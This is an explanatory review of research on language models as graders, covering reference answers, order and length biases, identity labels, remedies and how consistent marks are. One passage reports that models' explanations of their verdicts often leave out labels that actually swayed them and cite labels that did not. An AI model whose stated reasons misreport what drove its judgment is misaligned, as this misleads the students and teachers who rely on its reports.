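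The accuracy gap, $\text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s$, is zero for a grader that follows any reference equally well and 100 points for one that always relies on its own correct knowledge.

The researchers made false references in two main ways. In a random swap, they replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so Mowgli's enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. In a plausible swap, they used a believable mistake, such as saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

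| Accuracy gap, in points | GPT-4o, random | GPT-4o, plausible | GPT-5, random | GPT-5, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| SciQ | 48.7 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PopQA | 27.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong graders often disregard the reference and making a model larger does not solve the problem. Their results support this for most of the thirteen graders, but GPT-5 is a clear exception.

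The gap seems to come from a conflict between the reference and what the model already believes. It almost disappeared when the false reference was the grader's own wrong answer to the question. It was larger when the swapped-in name was famous than when it was obscure, and smaller for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones. The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict at first but the wrong one when asked to reason step by step. In all 50, GPT-4o's written reasoning used outside knowledge to override the reference. For the question about Mowgli, the reasoning called the reference incorrect and gave Shere Khan as the right answer.

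### Deferring to a false reference or disregarding it

The models that Yeadon and colleagues tested seemed to defer to false references, while most of the graders that Lee and colleagues tested seemed to disregard them. Much of this conflict comes from the design of the two experiments. Yeadon and colleagues had correct answers that contradicted the false solution, but none written to match it, so they could not distinguish a grader that followed the false solution from one that accepted only what both the solution and its own knowledge supported.

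The full results for science questions with random swaps make that distinction.

| Grader | Rejected true answers that contradicted the false reference | Accepted false answers that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 74.6% | 94.4% |
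| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o usually accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. Its accuracy was 49.8% because it rejected most answers that only one of them supported, not because it was guessing. In the Durham experiment, it would probably have looked deferential to the reference. GPT-5 followed the reference. The small Qwen reasoning model accepted most answers that either the reference or its own knowledge supported, so a false reference would have made it too lenient.

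Newer models seem to follow the reference more closely. On the same science questions, accuracy with a random false reference was 49.8% for GPT-4o, 56.7% for GPT-4.1 and 95.3% for GPT-5. All five Durham models are more recent than GPT-5. But newer models also differ in how they reason. Within the same generation, Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% in its ordinary version and 85.2% in the version trained to reason before answering.

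Training a model to reason and asking it to reason had different effects. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step, its error when given a false solution fell from 0.369 to 0.253, partly because it marked better in every condition. The DeepSeek model trained to reason had an error of 0.391, slightly worse than the ordinary version. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its gap on science questions with randomly swapped reference answers from 48.7 to 66.2 points, so it too relied more on its own knowledge. When the swapped answers were plausible, the same request narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

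The plausibility of the false reference also matters. On science questions, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of answers that matched a false reference when the reference was a random swap, but 60.5% when it was a plausible one. The Durham falsifications were closer to plausible swaps, since a force ten times too large is still the right kind of quantity. The physics questions also often required a calculation, while the science questions in SciQ mostly asked for a fact. A model may recognize a false fact immediately but need to do the calculation to recognize a false number. That would explain why the Durham models accepted wrong numbers when they marked without a reference solution, and accepted false solutions when they were given one.

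Instructions explain a smaller part. Telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference and ignore outside knowledge cut its gap on randomly swapped science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Another published prompt raised the gap to 74.3 points. The Durham prompt told models to compare the answer with the solution and be strict, which encourages them to defer to the solution, but it also told them to credit a clearly correct alternative method.

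These explanations do not account for all the differences in results. Qwen-2.5-7B rejected 96% of the true answers and Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 23%, although the two models belong to the same generation and had the same questions, references and instructions. In the Durham experiment, Grok's error with a false solution was almost twice Gemini's under identical conditions. Neither study ran the other's models or questions. Repeating the Durham experiment with added answers that match the false solutions would show whether recent models follow a false reference in physics or just refuse credit when anything disagrees.

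The false reference a teacher is most likely to encounter is a typo in the answer key. The Durham results suggest that a recent model will often mark down correct answers because of it, without flagging the error. Marking the answers a second time without the key would help catch such errors. If many answers get full marks without the key and zero with it, the key needs checking.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

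A true reference answer can still cause grading errors if it leaves out other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied this using short factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Of 624 answers, a grader that saw only the list graded 66 too strictly and 5 too leniently. Most of the overly strict grades occurred where the list was incomplete.

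The researchers examined 26 answers that the dataset had labelled wrong but that people who checked the facts judged correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, graders with only the reference list gave these answers about 0.3 on average. Graders that also had relevant facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm around this difference. If the answer matches the list, FactForm normally accepts it. If not, it uses a short note that a model has compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so the student's answer cannot influence the evidence. On new answers, FactForm marked correct ones too low by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the best grader that used only the list. It also gave wrong answers more credit, 0.07 on average compared with 0.03. The average of the two kinds of error was 0.077 for FactForm and 0.112 for the other grader.

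The outside facts did not help with answers that the dataset had labelled correct, where the simpler grader was more accurate. A complete and current list is hard to improve on. FactForm also costs about four times as much to run, and its method would be difficult to apply to school explanations. A grader can use Wikipedia to confirm that metal conducts heat well, but not to decide whether Ben has said enough to earn a third mark. A teacher may also leave a true answer out of the key on purpose, for example because the question tests a particular method.

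A reference answer for a logic proof can list every valid step, which is not possible for an essay or an explanation. Suppose a student knows A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and has to prove C. Writing B is a direct step towards C. Writing "if not B then not A" is also valid but brings the student no closer to C. A good tutor would accept that step as valid and suggest a shorter route.

In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) took 516 half-finished proofs from a university logic tutor and mapped every step that 15 inference rules allowed. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, each played a student and wrote a next step for each proof. The same models then classified the steps as optimal, valid but roundabout, or incorrect, and wrote two or three sentences of feedback without revealing the answer. They did this under three conditions, producing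 10,836 pairs of step and feedback. In the first condition, the model saw only the correct next step. In the second, it also saw the rule and the earlier lines that justified the step. In the third, it also saw the feedback from the first condition.

The models almost always classified optimal steps correctly. They often rejected valid but roundabout steps and accepted incorrect ones, with or without the full solution. Even when they classified a step correctly, their feedback was not reliably useful. Yasir and colleagues argue that the models lack diagnostic ability rather than information, and that a system with a full map of valid steps should diagnose the steps while the model handles the conversation.

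Every condition included the correct next step, so the experiment can't rule out that the reference itself led the models to reject valid alternatives, as the solution seemed to do for some correct physics answers. The students were also simulated, and the total of 10,836 implies that each model assessed only steps it had written itself. A model that had made a mistake could easily repeat it when judging, which may account for some of the incorrect steps it accepted. Real students' mistakes might be easier to spot.

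### References that the grader writes itself

When no reference answer exists, the grader can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do Before You Judge* with eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and several versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. The models judged answers from three mostly weaker models on 21 tasks, such as school mathematics and difficult multiple-choice questions.

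Without a reference, the models were too generous even when they reasoned step by step. On average across tasks, the share of answers they called correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. A model's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to judge someone else's answer to it. The partial correlation between the two, controlling for whether the judged answer was correct, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and task. When the models used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

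A closer relationship means that a grader's marks depend more on its own ability, which helps only if that ability is high. On the multiple-choice questions, self-written references improved judging once the model could answer more than half of them correctly. Lin and colleagues caution that this threshold would differ on other tasks.

A simple calculation shows why ability matters so much. Let $g$ be the chance that the grader answers a question correctly, $p$ the chance that the student does, and $s$ the chance that a wrong student gives the same wrong answer as a wrong grader. If the grader always follows its own reference and its mistakes are unrelated to the student's, its verdict is right with probability

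$$g + (1-g)(1-p)(1-s)$$

Suppose 60% of students answer correctly ($p = 0.6$) and, when the grader's own answer is wrong, 20% of the students who are wrong give that same answer ($s = 0.2$). A grader that answers 90% of questions correctly then gives the right verdict 93% of the time. One that answers 50% correctly gives the right verdict 66% of the time, only six points better than if it accepted every answer. Whenever the grader's own answer is wrong, it fails every correct student, which is the same effect as in the Durham false-solution experiment, on a smaller scale.

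The strongest models of late 2026 can answer most school questions, so this weakness should matter less for them than for the models in the study. But a correct answer is not always a good reference for awarding marks. A model could explain the spoon question well by describing how metal conducts heat away from the hand, without mentioning that the two spoons are at the same temperature. If it then marked against that explanation, it would give Ben full marks.

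## Experiments on order, length and other features that should not count

A grader can follow a reference answer closely and still react to features unrelated to it. Ben might pad his 2-mark answer about the spoons to a full page without adding a point, type it in slang, or put his name and school at the top. None of this should change his mark. Researchers test for such effects by changing one feature, keeping the content the same and comparing the verdicts. In many of these experiments a model chooses the better of two chatbot replies, so the same bias may not appear when a grader marks a single answer.

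### The order of two answers

Position bias is a change in a grader's verdict caused by the order in which it sees the material. In a well-known early study, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured it with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked three models to pick the better answer, showing them each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the paired answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart.

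Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 375 controlled pairs, scoring each bias as

$$b = P(\text{prefers the response with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the other})$$

A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means that the model always picks the response with the feature. No model scored above 0.04 for favoring the first position, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. But the two responses in this test were identical, and Zheng and colleagues' models also declared a tie on identical answers, so the low scores are not evidence of progress since 2023. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Soumik ran each judge in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of pairs. Some of these may have been ties in both orders, but its verdicts probably still depended on order fairly often.

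The order of two texts can change a model's verdict even when the model favours neither position overall. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good texts in known ways, such as by cutting sentences or changing numbers, and asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, to choose between the original and damaged versions. The verdict stayed the same in both orders for 63% of pairs in English, 67% in Hindi, 64% in Arabic and only 48% in Swahili. The model's overall preference for either position was below 0.1 in every language, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. KC used ten texts per language and tested only this one model, and larger graders may do much better.

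### Order when a grader marks one answer

Order can also matter when a model marks a single answer, because the prompt has to list the rubric levels in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a rubric level resembles answering a multiple-choice question. They had six open models rate stories, summaries and chatbot replies on five-level rubrics. They listed the levels in ten orders, with each level appearing twice in each position, so a model that ignored order would pick each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last level listed 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first level, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked every position close to 20% of the time.

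These preferences are modest, but they can change the outcome in close cases. When Xu and colleagues ranked several replies to the same prompt, reordering the rubric levels changed which reply ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order of the criteria also affected scores when a single grading prompt covered several criteria.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that reversing a rubric to run from 5 down to 1 changed GPT-4o's score on 20% to 24% of responses, depending on the dataset. The much smaller Qwen3-8B changed its score on 32% to 46%. GPT-4o's scores moved by less than 0.3 points on average. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed GPT-4o's score on 18% to 20% of responses. Scores can also vary between identical runs, so some of these changes may not be due to the new prompt.

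Some prompts list several accepted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as Soumik's, reports that larger models kept their verdicts when the order of the reference answers changed, while most smaller ones were more sensitive to the order. None of these experiments swapped the reference answer with the student's answer, so they don't show whether that order matters.

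The order of students' scripts can matter too. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast mark 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. It marked each report in a fresh session, then all of them in one continuing conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and then in reverse order. The researchers averaged three runs of each method and compared the results with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks place the students in exactly the same relative positions.

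The two alphabetical orders agreed at only 0.53, and they agreed with the fresh sessions at 0.37 and 0.51. In a separate test of all 180 reports, single runs in fresh sessions agreed with each other at 0.67 or better, although averages of three runs should normally agree more closely than single runs. A student's relative mark therefore seems to have depended partly on the file name. It is less clear that the conversation made marking less accurate. Fresh sessions placed 42% of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, and the two conversations placed 33% and 25% there, but these percentages seem to be only five, four and three reports out of 12.

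Grading several texts in one prompt carries a similar risk. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models scored search results for relevance. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave results much lower scores in a batch than one at a time, except for those at the very front of the batch. GPT-4o's scores changed little. If scores for students' scripts dropped in the same way, the first few students in each batch would have an unfair advantage.

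### Padding an answer, and marking a thin one

Verbosity bias is giving extra credit for length that adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 preferred it for two.

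Soumik's test used 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. The table shows the results beside those of a formatting test described below.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |
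| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Average of the five | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers. The longer versions also added elaboration, which some readers might find helpful, and Soumik did not have people check these pairs. When the shorter response was an incomplete copy of the longer one, all five models chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

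KC padded texts by repeating sentences, which is harder to defend as an improvement. Qwen2.5-7B chose the padded text in 7.5% of judgments in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each language had only 40 judgments, so the model chose the padded text three times in English and ten times in Hindi.

Essay marking seems to show the opposite. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues) compared GPT and Llama models with human markers. The models tended to give higher marks than people to short or undeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer essays with minor errors in grammar or spelling.

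The two findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. A padding test compares a grader's verdicts on two versions of the same content, while Mathew and colleagues compared its marks with people's marks on different essays. Suppose people give a thin essay 2 out of 10 and a full one 8, and a grader gives them 4 and 7. The grader marks the thin essay too high and the full one too low. Its marks still rise with length, and it might give the thin essay a 5 if the student padded it.

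One likely cause of the essay pattern is that models tend not to give very high or very low marks. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes several studies in which models' scores bunched towards the middle of the scale. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a study of psychology essays in which machine marks were more lenient than instructors' on weak work and harsher on strong work. Short essays are often weak, so this alone could make a grader look generous to short work. Longer essays also have more room for small errors, which may add to the effect.

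Rewarding padding is therefore a greater worry than giving thin work too much credit when a model judges overall quality, particularly when it compares two similar answers. The reverse is true when it scores essays of very different quality on one scale. Marking a short question with one mark per point should leave less room for both errors, but these experiments did not test it.

### Formatting, tone and grammar

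In Soumik's formatting test, each pair of responses had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used Markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version, as the second column of figures above shows. To check whether formatting made the responses better, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Few students write in Markdown, but text pasted from a chatbot may contain it.

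Tone has been easier to test on single answers. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models marked every version from 1 to 10 using a rubric but no reference answer, and were told not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

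| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the only statistically significant penalty was the 0.40 marks Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. One informal answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and a grader can check that step regardless of wording. But the models gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, so this test could have missed a bias that affects partly correct work.

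The essay result is harder to interpret because some of the lost marks might reflect a real drop in quality. Slang can make an argument less precise or less persuasive, and the human marks were for the questions, not for each rewritten version. All the prompts also included the instruction to ignore style, so the experiment shows that the instruction was not enough, but not whether it helped.

A scientific explanation falls somewhere between a calculation and an essay. Asha writes that warmth "drains out of your fingers", which is informal but makes the required point. A reference answer gives the grader a definite meaning to compare hers with, which may keep her from losing marks for her wording.

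### Work written by a language model

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. It matters in marking because students can submit AI-written work to a grader built on the same model. Measuring it requires human marks, since AI-written work might deserve its high marks. If $G$ is the grader's average mark and $H$ the human average for the same texts, one measure is

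$$(G_{\text{own}} - H_{\text{own}}) - (G_{\text{other}} - H_{\text{other}})$$

Subtracting the extra marks a grader gives to others' essays, compared with people's marks, corrects for a grader that marks all essays higher than people do. If it gives its own essays 3 marks more than people do and everyone else's 2 marks more, its self-preference is 1 mark.

In a related comparison, Zheng and colleagues had models and people judge pairs of replies. GPT-4's own replies won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and the difference for Claude-v1 was 25 points. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers did not conclude whether models favour their own replies. In Soumik's 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude replies, judges did not consistently prefer replies from their own model family.

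High marks alone do not show that grading is biased. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for a trial school-leaving exam in Estonia. Nineteen scored the maximum of 27, and the other scored 26. Human graders gave 764 student essays an average of 13.95, and none received 27 from both graders. However, GPT-4.1 wrote from guidance based on the marking rubric, so its essays might have deserved much of their higher marks.

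People also give AI essays good marks. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), expert markers for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, scored essays from several models without knowing their source. The averages were between 4 and 5 out of 6.

Xu and colleagues cite a possible explanation for self-preference, that models favour text they can easily predict. A model can easily predict its own text and text from closely related models. If this explanation is right, a student could gain from submitting AI-written work even when the grader is a different model, and a student with unusual phrasing could lose marks.

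### The student's identity, and reasons the grader leaves out

Identity tests keep the answer the same and change what the prompt says about its author. Hardy asked ChatGPT to mark a third-grade pupil's story from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. The story received 1 when the prompt said a "White" student had written it and 0 when it said a "Black" student had. The feedback also changed, from "several" errors to "numerous" ones.

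This test used one essay, graded once per label on 1 May 2024. If ChatGPT gave that essay 0 and 1 equally often regardless of the label, two runs would produce this result a quarter of the time. Hardy presents the result only as an illustration of how easily biased output can appear. It cannot show how common the problem is, or even that the label caused the difference.

Larger tests have had mixed results. A review, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, social class and type of school. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight models' errors on real essays by Asian and non-Asian writers, and by older and younger writers. Seven of the eight showed relatively little bias, although gaps between groups reached 5% on two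 of the five essay types.

An essay can reveal clues to a student's background even after names and labels are removed. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) used a dataset of more than 25,000 essays. When GPT-4o guessed from the essay alone, it was right about the writer's gender 86% to 96% of the time, and about whether English was their first language 75% to 87% of the time. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Essays with more unusual English may be both easier to identify and harder to mark, so this doesn't prove that recognising the writer caused the larger errors.

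A grader's explanation is a poor guide to whether such clues affected the mark. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed six models 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They added a made-up label to each text, such as "educated" or "uneducated", and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the model chose the first text, and how often its explanation mentioned the label. The table gives some of the contrasting results.

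| Label | Model and texts | Shift, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Human or AI author | Gemma-3-27B, stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | GPT-4o, stories | 8 | 1.5% |
| Black or White author | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 3 | 46% |

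The models preferred texts labelled educated, recent and human. Labels for gender and ethnicity shifted their choices only slightly and in no consistent direction, though changes in opposite directions would cancel out in this measure. In the last row, a model often mentioned a label that had almost no overall effect on its choices. Explanations can therefore leave out a label that mattered or cite one that didn't, and an auditor would do better to change the label and have the work graded again. These models chose between two texts, and labels may matter less when a grader checks one answer against specific points.

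Text inside a submission can also influence the grader that marks it.

Graders can also ignore material that should count. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models that can read images on 1,804 samples. The models scored single responses from 1 to 10, first with everything they needed and then with part of it missing or replaced. The table shows the average fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall.

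| Model | Image blanked out | Question removed | Unrelated question substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 28% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 21% | 100% |

At these rates, a response that first scored 10 would fall to about 1.8 with Gemini if the image were blank, but only to about 8.3 with GPT-5.1. A missing question is less serious, because a grader can sometimes guess it from the response. The image result matters for any question with a graph or diagram, because a grader could mark it confidently without using the picture. Teachers can check this by blanking out the diagram and seeing whether the mark changes.

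### What the remedies achieve

Soumik compared several remedies by how often the models' choices matched the human or correct verdict. The tests used 400 ordinary pairs of responses from MT-Bench and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage-point change in agreement for the least and most improved of the five models.

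| Remedy | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a misleading response |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in both orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differ | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five criteria before choosing | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| All three together | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Judging in both orders lowered agreement on the misleading pairs because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. Marking often resembles this second test, since an answer like Carla's is attractive but wrong. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest remedy here, and it also reduced the preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No remedy reduced verbosity bias in every model. However, step-by-step reasoning can lead a grader to override its reference answer, as GPT-4o sometimes did.

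For single answers, the nearest equivalent of judging a pair of answers in both orders is to shuffle the rubric levels and average the scores. Xu and colleagues compared ten different orders with ten repeats of the usual one. Shuffling raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.08, mainly for models with a strong position bias, and never clearly lowered it. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

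Marking each criterion in a separate request also reduces the halo effect, in which a grader scoring several criteria at once can let a good or bad general impression affect all the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, reports that separate requests halved this effect. Marking each student's script in a fresh session prevents earlier scripts from influencing later ones.

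Using several graders cancels a bias only when the graders differ on it. In a panel of Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, one model's preference for the last rubric level would partly offset the other's preference for the first. Averaging the votes of Soumik's five models would still leave a preference of 0.53 for formatted text, because all five prefer it. A panel can also be less accurate than its best member, as Yeadon and colleagues' committee was when it marked physics answers with the official solution.

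Telling a grader to ignore a feature is the easiest remedy, but the models Jadhav and colleagues tested still took up to 1.9 marks off informal essays after being told to ignore style. None of these experiments measured the effect of telling a grader to ignore length. Features such as formatting and names can be removed before marking, which is more dependable than asking the grader to ignore them. Length and phrasing are part of the answer, so a teacher has to test for their effects by having the model mark altered copies of real answers.

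## Repeated marking, confidence and referral to a person

A grader can give an answer nearly the same mark every time and still be wrong about it. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) had ChatGPT 4o mark 557 answers by 215 students on a University of Sydney postgraduate course about treating patients on ventilators. It marked the answers in five separate sessions, and the researchers compared its average mark for each answer with a human expert's. The averages had a reliability of 0.93, which met the researchers' standard for experts marking a high-stakes exam. But they were on average 1.34 marks out of 10 lower than the expert's marks, and more than 60% differed from the expert's by more than one mark. The intraclass correlation between the two was only 0.09.

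The 0.93 comes from generalisability theory, which splits the variation in a set of marks by its source. Some variation comes from real differences between answers, some from sessions that are harsher than others, and the rest from unsystematic changes in the mark for the same answer. Averaging the marks from several sessions reduces the unsystematic part, just as averaging the marks of several people reduces the effect of their individual errors.

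In Sydney, the variance between answers was 4.11, the unsystematic variance was 1.67, and the grader was almost equally harsh in every session. The reliability over five sessions is therefore about 0.93, although the paper's abstract puts it at 0.87. With one session it would be only 0.71, because a single mark typically fell about 1.3 marks from the answer's long-run average. A teacher who ran the grader once would have had much less consistent marks than the abstract's figure suggests.

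The calculation uses no human marks, so a grader that misread the rubric in the same way every time could still score close to 1. More sessions would reduce the random variation but not this error. Adding 1.34 to every mark would not have helped much either. If the differences follow a bell curve, between 52% and 61% of the corrected marks would still have been more than one mark from the expert's. This is a range because the paper gives the standard deviation of the differences as 1.55 in one place and 1.97 in another.

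Agreement was highest on checklist items, such as one mark for each of four treatment options named, and lowest on items that asked students to evaluate or analyse. Each answer had only one expert's mark, so some of the disagreement may come from the expert's own inconsistency. The model has also long been superseded, and it used rubrics that the course had written for people.

### Temperature, prompt wording and model version

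The temperature setting controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word. At zero the model should always choose the likeliest word, but the Sydney marks varied between sessions even at that setting. A higher temperature doesn't always produce more variation. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models judge single criteria as met or unmet, mostly at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7. All five runs gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, though a yes/no verdict has fewer possible values than a mark out of 10.

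Changing the prompt can increase grading errors far more. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked. The LLM graders received the reference solution, the rubric and an opening line that called them strict but fair. The researchers then replaced that line with three harsher sentences, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The table shows the average error out of 35. The two human markers differed by 2.61 on average.

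| Grader | Usual opening | Harsh opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 20.29 |

Of 17 open models, 14 ended up with an average error of 8 marks or more, and three of those gave almost every student zero. The cause was the instructions to withhold credit, which conflicted with a rubric that awards it in parts, and not the word "harsh". One of these models still gave almost no marks when "harsh" was replaced with "fair" and the other two sentences were kept. In two of the runs, the researchers read the explanations for work that had scored zero and found that 20% and 43% of them listed partial credit that the mark did not include, so students would have received feedback that contradicted their marks.

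On a second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh opening made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so the extra severity cancelled an existing error. Training five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers to the two exams made them less sensitive to such wording, and harsh openings then changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks.

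Smaller changes in wording matter too. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tried four prompt templates on answers from a data mining course. With no marked examples, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.29 with a basic template and 0.48 with a detailed one. With five examples, the basic template did better, at 0.60 compared with 0.52. A teacher who chose the detailed template before adding the examples would therefore have ended up with the worse of the two.

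A new model version can change the marks even if the prompt stays the same. In Habibullah and colleagues' table, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 almost halves the error. But GPT-5.4's totals were 4.45 marks too low on average, and a school might have corrected for this by adding 4.45 to each one. GPT-5.5's average error in either direction was 2.43, so its totals cannot have been more than 2.43 marks too low on average. If the school had kept the old correction, GPT-5.5's totals would have been at least two marks too high on average. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) also notes, in its review of earlier research, that models' essay marks fluctuate over time.

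A school can protect itself by fixing the model version where the supplier allows it, and by keeping a set of answers that staff have already marked. Running the grader on that set after every change to the model or prompt would show whether it had become harsher, more generous or less accurate. It would also show whether the school's rule for accepting marks still worked, since a new version can change the grader's confidence as well as its marks.

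### Four ways to estimate confidence

The simplest way to judge how far to trust a mark is to ask the model for a confidence score with it. A second method uses the probabilities the model computes for each possible output. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, that is its confidence in "yes". Some commercial services do not reveal these probabilities.

The third method is to mark the answer several times and measure the spread. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to measure it. Suppose ten runs on Ben's answer to the spoon question give one mark of 1, six of 2 and three of 3.

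| Measure | Ben's answer | If all ten runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different marks | 3 | 1 |
| Share of runs giving the commonest mark | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gap between the two commonest marks | 0.3 | 1 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.30 | 0 |

Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave mark $k$. It rises as the runs spread more evenly over more marks. None of the four measures depends on how far apart the marks are. Ten runs split evenly between 2 and 3 are rated as uncertain as ten split evenly between 0 and 3, although the second split matters much more to the student.

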